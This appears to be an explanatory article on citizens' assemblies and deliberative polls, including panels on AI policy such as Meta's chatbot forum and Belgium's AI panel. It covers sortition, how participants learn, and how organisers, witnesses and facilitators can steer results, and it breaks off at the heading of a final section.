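# Citizens' Assemblies and Deliberative Polls on AI Risk and Innovation

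## What are citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls?

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are ways of finding out what members of the public think about a policy question once they have had time to study it. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and similar traits. The members read briefing materials, question specialists and advocates, and discuss the question in small groups with a facilitator. They then vote on recommendations or fill in a questionnaire. Governments have put abortion law, voting systems, nuclear power and climate policy to such groups, and more recently artificial intelligence. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a research institute that promotes the method, reports that 733 such groups met between 1986 and October 2023.

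Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are both types of mini-public. Escobar and Elstub, in *Blueprints for Democratic Wellbeing*, define a mini-public as a forum in which a cross-section of the public deliberates on evidence to inform a decision. Under their definition, the organisers choose members by lottery and give them the means to take part, such as pay and expenses.

### The formats and what they produce

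A citizens' assembly is the largest and slowest kind of mini-public that makes joint recommendations. It usually has between 40 and 200 members, who meet over several days or weekends. They first learn about the subject from specialists, campaigners and people the decision would affect, and they can often ask for more witnesses. Then they weigh the options, draft recommendations and vote. The final report often includes a minority report for views that lost. In the best-known case, Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters in a 2018 referendum chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

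A citizens' jury works the same way on a smaller scale, usually with 12 to 30 people. Jurors hear witnesses before answering a set question, called the charge. According to Participedia's *Citizens' Jury* (2010), an entry in an online encyclopedia of public participation, many juries pass a recommendation only with a supermajority, generally 70% or more. How the jurors split can matter as much as their verdict. When a South Australian jury of about 350 people considered storing nuclear waste, two thirds rejected the idea outright, and the remaining third wrote a minority report asking for discussion to continue.

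Organisers use these names loosely. In the United Kingdom, the word "jury" gained a bad reputation in the 1990s and 2000s, which is probably one reason many later British juries were called assemblies. Snohomish County, in Washington State, held a "civic assembly" on its own use of AI in 2026, but it was the size of a jury, with 29 residents taking part according to *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a report by the local radio station KNKX.

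In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, and gathers for a weekend to discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. They then answer the same questions again, which produces a table of individual opinions before and after deliberation. Because participants don't have to agree on a joint recommendation, the sample can be much larger than in a citizens' assembly, but they also cannot propose options that the questionnaire leaves out.

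Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, compared 289 cases for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Her averages show how far apart the formats lie. (Her jury category takes in some larger panels that others call assemblies, hence the figure of 34. The consensus conference is a Danish relative of the jury.)

| Format | Average panel | Average meeting time | Product |
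|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | 18.8 days | Detailed recommendations, passed by vote |
| Citizens' jury | 34 people | 4.1 days | Joint recommendations |
| Consensus conference | 16 people | 4.0 days | Recommendations that the whole panel usually has to accept |
| Deliberative poll | 226 people | 1.6 days | Individual opinions before and after |

A before-and-after table has an obvious weakness: opinions may move for reasons that have nothing to do with the weekend. The remedy is a control group, which answers both questionnaires but attends nothing. Suppose that 50% of participants favour compulsory safety tests for AI systems before they meet, and 62% afterwards. Suppose also that a scandal over a faulty system fills the news in the same weeks, and that support in the control group rises from 50% to 55%. The participants moved by 12 points, but 5 of those would probably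 have come anyway. Researchers call the remainder the difference-in-differences:

(62 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 7 points.

The calculation assumes that, without the weekend, participants' opinions would have changed as the control group's did. It also measures only the weekend's overall effect, so it cannot separate the effects of the briefing, the experts and the conversation.

America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, had such a control group. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compares 523 participating voters with 844 others from the same national survey panel. The control group's policy views hardly changed, so it is reasonable to credit the participants' shifts to the event. Many published results give only the participants' figures. For example, Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports that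 in a 2011 poll in South Korea, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. Ordinary news seldom moves opinion by 35 points, so deliberation is the most likely cause. The same page reports shifts of 8 or 9 points in other countries, which are much harder to interpret without a control group.

### Where the formats came from

The political scientist Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in 1971, while writing a dissertation on social ethics, and founded the Jefferson Center in 1974 to develop it. Peter Dienel arrived at a similar design in Germany in the same decade. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which the government had created to assess the social effects of new technology, held its first consensus conference, on gene technology. A small lay panel spent a weekend preparing questions, then put them to specialists in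 public and wrote its conclusions. By Participedia's count, the board ran more than 20 of these conferences before the government dissolved it in 2011. James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll in 1988, drawing on ancient Athens and Gallup's opinion surveys. Stanford University, where he now works, counts more than 150 held since. British Columbia convened the first large citizens' assembly in 2004, to design a new voting system without leaving the job to the parties that would compete under it.

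### How the lottery works

Choosing people by lot is called sortition. Classical Athens filled most of its public offices that way, from among citizens who volunteered. Modern organisers also depend on volunteers, so they run the lottery in two stages. They first send invitations to a large random set of people or addresses. They then draw the panel at random from those who accept, using quotas that match the population, which is called stratification.

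FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, sent out 16,200 invitations for a panel on AI that met over three weekends in 2024. About one person in fifteen accepted, 1,070 in all, and 60 of them got a seat. The ministry balanced the panel by gender, age, profession, language, whether people lived in a town or the countryside, and the nationality of each person's mother.

Quotas are necessary because people who accept such invitations differ from the general population. Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* reports that Climate Assembly UK drew its 110 members from 1,727 volunteers, 63% of whom had the highest level of education, compared with 27% of the population. A simple random draw would have given this group about 69 seats, when its proportional share was about 30. Holding the group to 30 seats so that the panel matches the population means giving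 each of its volunteers roughly a one in 37 chance of selection, compared with about one in eight for other volunteers.

Stratification corrects only for the traits on the organisers' list. Climate Assembly UK had a quota for views on climate change because worried people had volunteered in greater numbers. The Belgian ministry's list doesn't include views on AI, so a panel could match the census exactly and still have too many enthusiasts or too many frightened people. Panels can also lose members after selection. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that organisers in Snohomish County selected 40 residents, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to the vote.

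Small panels also have a large sampling error, a problem that DemocracySpot's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (2023) raises. Even with a perfect lottery and no refusals, the margin of error is about 18 points either way for a panel of 29 people and 13 points for a panel of 60, compared with about 4 points for a deliberative poll of 523. An assembly's vote of 58% to 42% is therefore weak evidence of what a majority of the country would conclude, though the recommendation may still be well argued.

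### Polls, consultations and stakeholder events

An ordinary opinion poll has a large sample and shows what people think now, which may be very little on an unfamiliar subject. A single citizen has almost no influence on policy and so has little reason to spend evenings reading about it, which political scientists call rational ignorance. Deliberation changes that only for the participants. The result is an estimate of what the public would think if it had studied the question, but a politician who acts on it still has to face voters who haven't.

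An open consultation has the opposite fault. Anyone may answer, so those with time, money or a strong interest do. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator of the Snohomish assembly who used to gather public comments for a nearby city, told KNKX that older, retired homeowners often dominate such exercises while younger working families stay away. A consultation is good at collecting arguments and objections, but the number of replies is not a reliable measure of how common each view is.

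Stakeholder events are easier to mistake for assemblies because they can use the same discussion methods. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes one example, the Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange of 26 March 2026, where 99 people from government, health care, finance, academia, civil society and the wider public met for one day. They heard talks by specialists, most of them from the university, and then worked in groups at thirteen tables. Each group discussed one prompt and wrote three policy actions on cards, which facilitators sorted on a shared wall. The account of the method mentions no lottery or quotas. The university then wrote the recommendations itself, and it states that they are not a verbatim record of what participants produced.

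One of them calls for the UK government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI, with the university as its institutional partner. That may well be a good idea, but it comes from an organisation that would benefit, and it followed a day's discussion among people many of whom had a professional stake. It is not evidence of what a random sample of Scots would want. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, a news item on the event, correctly calls the exchange a "stakeholder assembly" and reserves "citizens' assembly" for a body chosen by random sampling.

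### Fact, value and trade-off

Whether AI is too technical for lay panels, as people who doubt them usually say, depends largely on the question. Some questions are factual, such as how often a system that screens benefit claims makes mistakes, and whether it makes more of them for some groups than for others. A vote among 60 citizens can't settle these, because the answers have to be measured. Others are questions of value, such as whether someone calling in an emergency is owed a human to talk to, and engineers have no special authority on those.

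Most questions governments ask about AI involve trade-offs that depend on both facts and values. In Snohomish County, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time. Others wanted a limit closer to 5%. If county staff get 10% of the same cases wrong, a 5% limit would shut down some systems that make fewer mistakes than the people replacing them, and a 15% limit would keep some that make more. To choose a limit, the panel therefore needs to know the staff's error rate, which is a fact. It also needs to make a value judgment about whether a machine's mistake is worse than a clerk's, perhaps because it is harder to appeal.

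The Belgian panel's best-known conclusion was that deepfakes, fabricated video of real people, deserve a higher risk level than the European Union's AI Act gives them. That conclusion also rests partly on a belief about how much harm deepfakes do and partly on a view of how much that harm matters. The University of Edinburgh overstates the political side when it writes of funding and governing AI that "These are not technical questions. They are political ones." One of its examples, how to fund AI infrastructure so that a country stays competitive, is both technical and political.

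### Four senses of stability

A legislator who wants to rely on a mini-public's conclusion needs to know whether it would hold, and that can mean four different things.

Persistence is whether participants still hold their considered judgments, the opinions they reached through learning and discussion, some months later. Researchers test this by surveying them again, ideally alongside the control group. Replicability is whether another panel given the same charge and materials would have reached the same conclusion. The rules for passing a recommendation can make the result depend on a single vote. In Snohomish, a proposal that AI should be a tool for employees and never a replacement for a whole department got 79% of the 29 votes cast, one vote short of the 80% it needed.

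A conclusion resists steering if it would stay the same under reasonable changes in how the organisers write the charge, choose the witnesses and edit the briefing materials. Some Snohomish participants complained that facilitators kept cutting short their concerns about the environmental harm from data centres. They wrote their own recommendations on the subject, which the organisers eventually agreed to print as an appendix. The last sense, whether a conclusion holds when the facts change, matters more for AI than for most subjects, because the systems a panel hears about may be out of date before its report reaches a committee.

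A conclusion can pass one of these tests and fail another. Two panels may agree because both read the same slanted briefing, so high replicability can result from steering. Participants may keep an opinion for a year only because nobody has told them that the technology has changed. A change of mind is not always a defect. Someone who accepts a 15% error limit when staff do no better, and rejects it once far more accurate systems are on sale, has kept the same values. A regulator who copied only the 15% limit into law would keep it after the reason for accepting it had gone.

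## How do lay participants learn enough to judge a technical question?

To set an error limit for a county's AI systems, a panel needs a handful of facts, such as the error rate of the county's own staff, but it doesn't need to know how to build the systems. Much of the work of teaching a lay panel therefore happens before anyone meets, when the organisers decide which facts the panel needs to answer the question. Participants then encounter those facts in a document, small-group discussion and experts' answers.

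Assemblies and deliberative polls go through much the same steps, but a poll is easier to follow from start to finish because the organisers fix its proposals in advance. In October 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, held a poll about chatbots with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the poll's design and its 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. One of the proposals was that informed users should be able to use AI chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. This is a moral question, but a sensible answer also depends on how the software behaves.

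### Drafting the charge and the briefing

The charge for the Meta poll was to say what principles should guide how generative AI, software that produces text or images, interacts with users. According to Democracy Technologies, an online outlet that sent an observer, Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics with the Stanford researchers. Charges are often this broad. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives two guiding questions for a later poll on agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user: how people should use them, and where users see the most value in them.

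Nobody can answer a question that broad on a rating scale, so the organisers of the 2023 poll split it into twelve narrower ones, such as whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations and whether people should be able to use chatbots for romance. Under these they wrote 38 proposals, with background material and arguments for and against.

Organisers can also take their proposals from a law, as they did in a 2025 poll that used Colorado's act on algorithms that make decisions about people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists the topics, which included housing, health care and the legal duties of companies that develop and use such systems. A law gives participants something specific to judge, but the poll becomes dated when the law changes. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026)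 reports that Colorado has since replaced the act, which industry had criticised.

The 50-page briefing for the Meta poll covered the basics of how chatbots work and the topics for discussion. The organisers also showed video versions during the event, which must have helped anyone who had not finished the document. An advisory committee vetted the text and supplied many of the experts who later answered questions. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute reports that academics and non-profit groups similarly checked the briefing for the 2025 forum on agents for balance and accuracy, and that some of them then sat on the expert panels. This overlap means the experts know what participants have read, but an error or slant that a reviewer missed on paper may also go uncorrected in person.

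Vetting is more convincing when the reviewers disagree with one another. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes a Tanzanian experiment on natural gas policy in which a panel of researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders and politicians from all three major parties approved the information video. Each panel member had a reason to object to a script that favoured someone else.

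### What happens in the small groups

At an in-person poll, a trained moderator leads each small group without offering opinions. The Meta poll had no human moderators. Participants met in video rooms of about ten people on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which more than 30,000 people had used by the end of 2025. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), by the platform's developers Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, explains how it does the moderator's jobs.

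| Job | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Sharing out speaking time | Gives each speaker up to 45 seconds and keeps a queue that everyone can see; anyone can break in for 15 seconds |
| Drawing in silent members | Sends a prompt to the whole room after 20 seconds of silence, and to an individual who hasn't spoken for about three minutes |
| Keeping to the agenda | Displays the arguments on the current item and moves on when most of those voting agree, or when the group has overrun by 20% |
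| Preparing questions for the experts | Sets aside 15 minutes for members to write, rank and edit questions, then choose two |
| Dealing with abuse | Flags suspect language, polls the other members and alerts a human supervisor |

Besides encouraging people to talk, the software follows the conversation through a live transcript and tracks which arguments from the briefing the group has neglected. Some prompts ask a quiet member for an opinion on one of these arguments. A group that had talked only about personal freedom might then consider an argument about dependence, though nobody has to discuss it.

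Participants write their own questions for the experts. Each person can submit one, and the group ranks them by Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. The group then discusses the questions in that order while the people who wrote them improve the wording, and two final rankings select the pair that goes forward. When many rooms have sent in questions, the organisers can use an AI program that clusters similar ones and either picks a representative set or writes new questions to represent each cluster.

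Stanford's guidelines bar human moderators from correcting false statements, and the developers applied the same rule to the software. The screen shows information that the organisers have already vetted, and the rest is up to the participants. The rule protects the neutrality of the process, but it can leave technical errors uncorrected. If someone wrongly tells the room that no company can read a user's conversations with its chatbot, the mistake will stand unless another member knows better or the group thinks to ask an expert.

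Democracy Technologies watched one group discuss the proposal on romance. The first speaker had no objection as long as users knew what they were dealing with, and mentioned *Her*, a film about a lonely man who falls in love with a voice assistant. Another participant found the idea creepy but added that it might do less harm than prostitution. Neither needed to know how a language model works, but both relied on beliefs about how such relationships affect people, which researchers can study.

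Many participants in the discussions didn't realise they could end a 45-second speaking turn early, so their groups sat through silences that a human moderator would have ended. A few people kept their cameras off and ignored the prompts.

Time was also short. Gelauff and colleagues list 3.8 hours of scheduled room time per participant, or six minutes for each of the 38 proposals, before subtracting the instructions and the work on questions. Six minutes is enough for eight full speaking turns, so in a room of ten, somebody will usually say nothing about a given proposal. Their figures also imply that the average participant spent only about two hours in the rooms, although that average includes people who left early.

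Replacing the human moderator with software seems to make little difference to how participants' opinions change. Gelauff and colleagues cite an experiment in Finland in which Kimmo Grönlund's team randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or on a video call, or to use the platform without one. Opinions shifted in similar ways in all three groups. Mirko Reul's team found mostly the same in Nepal, using an audio-only version. These results are good evidence that the platform doesn't distort people's conclusions, but weaker evidence that people learn as much on it, since opinions can change without much learning.

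### Experts and the second questionnaire

On each day of the Meta poll, the groups followed their discussions with a joint session in which six AI specialists answered questions the groups had chosen. This order lets the experts spend their time on what participants have found confusing or disputed. A lecture might cover the subject more evenly, because answers to questions fill only the gaps that people have noticed, and beginners often don't know which gaps are important.

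Participants then rated the proposals again in private. For the romance proposal, this produced a new distribution of ratings, which the organisers could compare with the first one and with the ratings of 1,108 people in the control groups. Members of a citizens' assembly work toward a joint text, so they have more reason to press one another on details and to give way.

### Turning a technical matter into a choice

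The romance proposal describes someone who knows that a chatbot is a machine and wants it as a partner anyway. Organisers also use small scenarios like this to explain much more technical matters. A language model writes by choosing one likely word after another, and developers can adjust how often it takes a less likely one. Most people don't know what that setting does, so organisers of the Meta poll asked participants whether chatbots should favour predictable answers or more original ones that might sometimes offend. Anyone who has used a chatbot can form a view on that, because the question is about how the setting affects the user.

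Putting a technical question into lay terms always leaves something out. A developer might well want a chatbot to be original when it writes a poem and predictable when it explains a prescription, but a single choice between the two doesn't allow for that. The condition "If the users are informed" is a larger omission, because it assumes that designers have already solved the problem of informing users. It is unclear whether a notice on a screen properly informs a lonely person, and participants who accept the proposal haven't resolved that question. A legislator who cites their support for unrestricted use must also provide evidence that users are informed.

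Sandefur and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in Tanzania, which had discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual output. Economists disagree about how quickly a poor country should spend such a windfall, and the researchers asked the public to answer on a seven-point scale from saving for the future to spending now. But some economists count money for schools and clinics as an investment in the future, while others call it consumption. A respondent who chose "spend now" because she wanted a school might therefore have had the same aim as one who chose to save. The researchers also asked separately about social services and infrastructure, which recovers part of the distinction. Several simple questions can capture distinctions that a single question misses, as long as the organisers identify those distinctions beforehand.

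### Separating reading, experts and discussion

A control group can't show which part of a deliberative poll changes people's minds. Two experiments have gone some way toward finding out.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), analysed the answers of 132 people from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, who met for a weekend in March 2002. Participants discussed whether to expand, keep or end passenger flights at the local airport, and whether towns should share the property tax revenue from new businesses or each keep their own. The researchers sent everyone a briefing on both issues, then randomly chose half of the groups to discuss the airport first and the other half to start with revenue sharing. Participants answered the questionnaire before the weekend, after the first session and at the end.

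By the time participants answered the middle questionnaire, both halves had received the same invitation and reading and had spent the same morning with strangers and experts. They differed only in what they had discussed, so any difference between their answers on either issue should come from the formal session.

| Change between the first and middle questionnaires | Discussed revenue sharing | Discussed the airport |
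|---|---|---|
| Support for non-compulsory revenue sharing over local control (scale from −1 to 1) | +0.313 | −0.012 |
| Support for expanding air service over ending it (scale from −1 to 1) | −0.085 | −0.168 |
| Correct answers about revenue sharing | +40.4 points | +6.3 points |
| Correct answers about the airport | +8.8 points | +15.6 points |

The result on revenue sharing is very clear. The people who discussed it moved by nearly a sixth of the whole scale, while the others stayed where they were. When the others discussed it that afternoon, they moved too, by 0.318 between the middle and final questionnaires, and the two halves ended up close together. Support for airport expansion fell in both halves, and the difference between them could easily be chance. Most of that smaller change probably came from the reading and from talk at home.

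Farrar and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. If they are right, a session should change opinions most on questions that few people have thought about, such as who is liable when a hiring algorithm discriminates, and less on questions that have been in the news for years. But the evidence covers only two issues in one city, which is too little to establish a general rule.

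The Tanzanian experiment, from 2015, was larger and tested the effect of information alone. Sandefur and colleagues interviewed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban blocks. They showed 702 of them, chosen at random, a half-hour video on the gas discovery and the policy options. They invited 401 of those 702 to a two-day meeting in Dar es Salaam with small groups and expert panels, and 370 came. Weeks later, the researchers reached 93% of the original sample by telephone.

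Each figure is the difference from people in places where nobody saw the video, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary in the population. A fall of 0.29, the largest change of opinion in the table, would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 39th.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and two-day meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | +0.13 | +0.33 |
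| Support for exporting gas over cheap energy at home | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for paying the revenue to households in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services over infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Support for saving the revenue over spending it | +0.01 | −0.04 |

People learned something from the video, but it had no detectable effect on their policy views. The meeting changed views on exports, cash payments and social services, and probably on oversight, where the estimate is less certain. It had no detectable effect on views about whether to save or spend.

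Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, not information, produced these changes, but their design supports a weaker claim. The video lasted only thirty minutes, while the meeting lasted two days, and people who went to the meeting came away knowing more than people who had only seen the video. That extra information may have caused some of the change in opinion. A fair test of discussion would give another group two days of expert answers and no chance to talk among themselves. Neither experiment included such a group, and Farrar and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from small groups and how much from expert panels.

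Sending people a leaflet or a video is no substitute for bringing them together, at least on an unfamiliar subject. This evidence does not show whether the experts or the conversation among citizens matters more.

### How researchers measure learning

The standard way to measure learning is a short quiz that participants take before and after deliberating. The New Haven quiz had eight questions, on topics such as the region's population, the airport's official classification and whether state law let towns share property tax revenue. Over the weekend, the average score rose from 36.8% to 59.1%, or from about three correct answers to nearly five.

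Guessing makes such scores harder to interpret. Two of the items concerned revenue sharing, one with two possible answers and one with three, so a person who guessed at both would score 42% on average. Participants began at 25%, presumably because many admitted that they didn't know. If the weekend had only made them more willing to guess, their scores would have risen even though they had learned nothing. Guessing can't fully explain the New Haven results, because the half that discussed revenue sharing first scored 64% on the middle questionnaire, well above what guessing would give. The other half, who had the same briefing at home but had not yet discussed the topic, scored 34%.

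Feeling informed is different from being informed, and it is much easier to measure because organisers can ask people to rate their own understanding. Such ratings are bound to be generous after a pleasant weekend. Some participants may leave confident but wrong, while others may feel less sure than before because they have learned how much specialists disagree. Participants in the Meta poll gave the event at least 8 out of 10 in every country, which shows that they valued it, but finding out whether they understood how a chatbot uses their data requires a quiz.

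Answers to opinion questions sometimes offer indirect evidence of learning. Chang and colleagues asked participants whether chatbots replicate biases in their training data, which is broadly true. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States but by only 3 or 4 in Brazil and Germany. Some of that rise probably reflects learning, though people who are wary of AI may agree with any criticism of it. The share who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose by 7 to 12 points, depending on the country. Quite a few participants seem to have tried a chatbot between the two surveys, and using one may well have taught them things that are hard to learn from a briefing.

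Even a good quiz can test the wrong knowledge. The Tanzanian quiz included questions about when and where companies had found the gas and roughly how much revenue to expect. These are sensible things for a voter to know, but someone could get them all right without understanding why a sudden surge in export income can damage a country's other industries. In an AI poll, the equivalent mistake would be to ask which company makes which chatbot. A fact is worth testing if getting it wrong would change how someone rates a proposal.

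### Is a weekend long enough?

One objection is that panels have at most a few days to learn about machine learning, which engineers spend years studying. Participants would pick up some vocabulary and a false sense of competence, then vote on things they don't understand. Tanzanian policymakers had the same doubt about natural gas, privately telling researchers that subsistence farmers could not deliberate meaningfully on something so complex.

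With a few exceptions, the meeting changed the views of poorer and less knowledgeable participants about as much as everyone else's. Opinion moved toward exporting the gas, as recommended by the economists the researchers consulted. It did not move toward the International Monetary Fund's traditional advice to save the money. Participants may not have followed the argument for saving, or they may just as well have understood it and decided that a poor country needs clinics now. Whether participants agree with experts is therefore a poor test of what they learned.

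Most questions put to a panel require participants to understand only a small part of the science. Suppose a panel has to decide whether a welfare office may stop payments when an AI system flags a claim as fraudulent. The system checks 1,000 claims, 10 of them fraudulent, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will catch nine or ten of the frauds but also flag about 50 honest claims, so about five out of every six people it flags have done nothing wrong. Many people would expect a "95% accurate" system to do far better than that. An expert can explain the arithmetic in five minutes, and it bears more directly on the decision than how the system learned to spot fraud. The panel would also want to know how long an appeal takes and whether claimants receive any money in the meantime, which a caseworker can explain better than an engineer.

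This reply assumes that whoever prepared the five-minute briefing chose the right material. Participants can't easily tell what a briefing has left out, and with six minutes for each proposal they have little chance to find out. Members of a citizens' assembly are in a better position because they can go home, think of what they failed to ask and call another witness the following weekend.

More time helps less when the specialists disagree about the facts. If one expert believes that a safety test would reveal a dangerous ability in an AI system and another believes that it wouldn't, a lay panel has little to go on except which of them seems more trustworthy. The organisers would do better to leave that dispute to researchers and ask the panel what a company should have to do while it remains unresolved. The panel can answer that question without deciding which expert is right, as long as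 both have explained the consequences of being wrong.

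## Can experts, organisers or sponsors steer the result?

Participants in a mini-public depend on other people for the question, the facts and sometimes the final wording. Anyone who controls one of these can influence the conclusion, often without meaning to. Researchers have run randomised experiments on facilitators. The evidence on questions and witnesses is weaker because it comes mostly from observers of a few panels, who couldn't see what the same people would have decided under other conditions.

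### The charge and the missing options

In 2023 the European Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU for three weekends to discuss virtual worlds, the immersive online spaces that companies such as Meta were promoting. It asked them what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, point out that this wording assumes virtual worlds will be developed. A participant who thought Europe should spend its money on something else had no obvious place to say so. More than a quarter of the 23 recommendations concerned research, innovation and the labour market. Only one mentioned penalties for companies, and only one mentioned binding legislation.

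Petit and Oleart also attended all three weekends of the Belgian foreign ministry's 2024 panel on AI and found the same assumption. The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe and stressed that the continent was falling behind the United States and China. The panel's final texts mentioned risks 14 times, but the proposals leaned towards competitiveness, private investment and low taxes. Petit and Oleart use the term "citizenwashing" for when an institution presents a policy it already favours as the wish of ordinary citizens.

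Their observations are detailed, but they can't show that the charge caused the result. Many Europeans might favour investment in AI under any wording, and the Belgian panel departed from existing policy when it asked for stricter treatment of deepfakes. Researchers would have to give two versions of the charge to randomly chosen halves of a panel to isolate its effect.

Critics on the other side of politics make a similar complaint about climate assemblies. The IEA's *Citizens assemblies and mandate manufacturing*, an opinion piece from a British free-market think tank, describes Climate Assembly UK as 108 people "hectored by green activists for six weekends". The piece offers more rhetoric than evidence, but its complaint has some merit. Parliamentary committees asked the assembly how the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050, not whether it should. The committees could fairly reply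 that the target was already law. An assembly's charge can take a settled decision as given, as long as nobody later cites the assembly's answers as public support for that decision.

The range of options given to an assembly matters as much as the question. In *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations*, Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) compared the British assembly with the French climate convention of 2019 and 2020. Four academics helped design the British process, whose structure privileged expert opinion in both the discussions and the 50 recommendations. In France, 150 citizens spent nine months writing and revising their own measures, and finished with 149. Neither assembly made much progress on ideas for deeper changes to the economy. The French also had more time and a remit that mentioned social justice, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from letting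 citizens write the measures.

Professional guidance on charges is sensible but easy to ignore. DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023) tells organisers to share a dilemma rather than "sell a solution". newDemocracy's *Framing the Remit*, from an Australian foundation that runs such panels, warns conveners against choosing an issue on which they have an approach to advocate. Taken literally, that would rule out many government panels, because ministries usually already have a policy when they convene one. CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, notes that policy actors often decide an assembly's format and focus. A more workable safeguard is an oversight group that includes opponents of the policy and must approve the charge before invitations go out.

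### Witnesses

The closest studies of witnesses concern Ireland's citizens' assembly, which took up climate change in 2017. Demski and colleagues summarise two of them. Muradova's team found that the assembly was more likely to adopt a proposal if speakers communicated it well and if it came up repeatedly. Van Beek's team found that the way organisers staged expertise widened the choice of policies but narrowed the discussion of values.

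The effect of repetition is hard to interpret. Participants are right to take notice when five independent specialists recommend the same thing, but the repetition adds very little evidence if the five trained together and read the same journals. A lay panel will struggle to tell the difference.

More than 40 experts took part in the Belgian AI panel, most of them from universities, consultancies and business. Petit and Oleart saw no critical experts from trade unions or digital rights groups. Most speakers in the opening session emphasised AI's potential. Deepfakes were a notable exception, and they became the subject of the panel's best-known demand. This is consistent with witnesses shaping conclusions, but fabricated videos are also easy to understand and alarming without an expert's help.

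The order of the evidence may matter too. The Belgian organisers gave participants no initial briefing and began with a demonstration of 15 applications of AI. They also circulated a list of books and films that included works by Microsoft's president and a co-founder of DeepMind alongside *Blade Runner 2049*. When participants were more critical than expected, the organisers changed the choice of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the mood. Petit and Oleart report that none of the earlier witnesses had attacked AI head-on, so the change was not a fair correction for one-sided criticism. Organisers begin to steer the result when they change the evidence because they are uneasy about where opinion is going.

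The usual safeguard is to recruit people who disagree with one another. At America in One Room, the 2019 deliberative poll in Dallas, specialists with opposing views and a non-partisan committee vetted the briefing (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). Assemblies can also let members call their own witnesses to fill gaps they notice. Software may help with the gaps they miss, although someone still has to decide which arguments count as missing. In two randomised chatroom experiments, Gilardi (2025, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*) found that a bot that looked for missing arguments and introduced them widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI.

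Disclosure takes less effort than any of this. At the EU panel on virtual worlds, the organisers played a three-minute promotional film by the carmaker Renault without warning that it was one-sided. If organisers publish a list of witnesses with their employers and funders, participants can discount such material, and outsiders can object while there is still time to invite someone else.

### Facilitators

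Spada and Vreeland's *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013) tested the influence of moderators on 107 students in a political science class at Yale. The students discussed the course's written work and exams in groups of about five, then took a vote that bound the whole class. They didn't know they were in an experiment. Some moderators stayed neutral, while others briefly argued for an option the researchers had assigned at random.

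In groups with neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for the less popular form of written work. Where the moderator argued for it, about 38% did. In the vote on the exam, moderators who argued against the favourite option cut its support from 94% to about 74%. Neither intervention overturned a majority, but a shift of 20 points would reverse many of the votes that mini-publics take. The experiment involved only about twenty small groups, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The moderators also gave a reason for their opinion, which may have convinced some students.

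Meeting leaders had a larger effect in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the UN Development Programme organised a national consultation on economic priorities. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, cited by Spada and Vreeland, found that the identity of a meeting's leader accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes. Those leaders were officials and civil society figures with their own views and standing. Organisers of assemblies and deliberative polls train facilitators to keep their opinions to themselves, so these facilitators are unlikely to have such a large effect.

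A facilitator can still influence a discussion by deciding who speaks. During a session on military AI at the Belgian panel, a participant said that speakers kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's actions against Palestinians. A moderator cut the participant off and called on someone else, though the expert later addressed the point briefly.

Participants' ratings, which organisers often cite as proof of fairness, reveal only the bias that participants notice. Most of the Yale students liked the process, including those whose moderator had been lobbying them. A better check is to assign facilitators to groups at random and compare the results by facilitator. If one facilitator's groups keep reaching unusual conclusions, the organisers should find out why. Software moderators can't show favour through tone of voice, but people write the list of arguments their prompts come from, and that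 list may be biased.

### Whoever writes the final text

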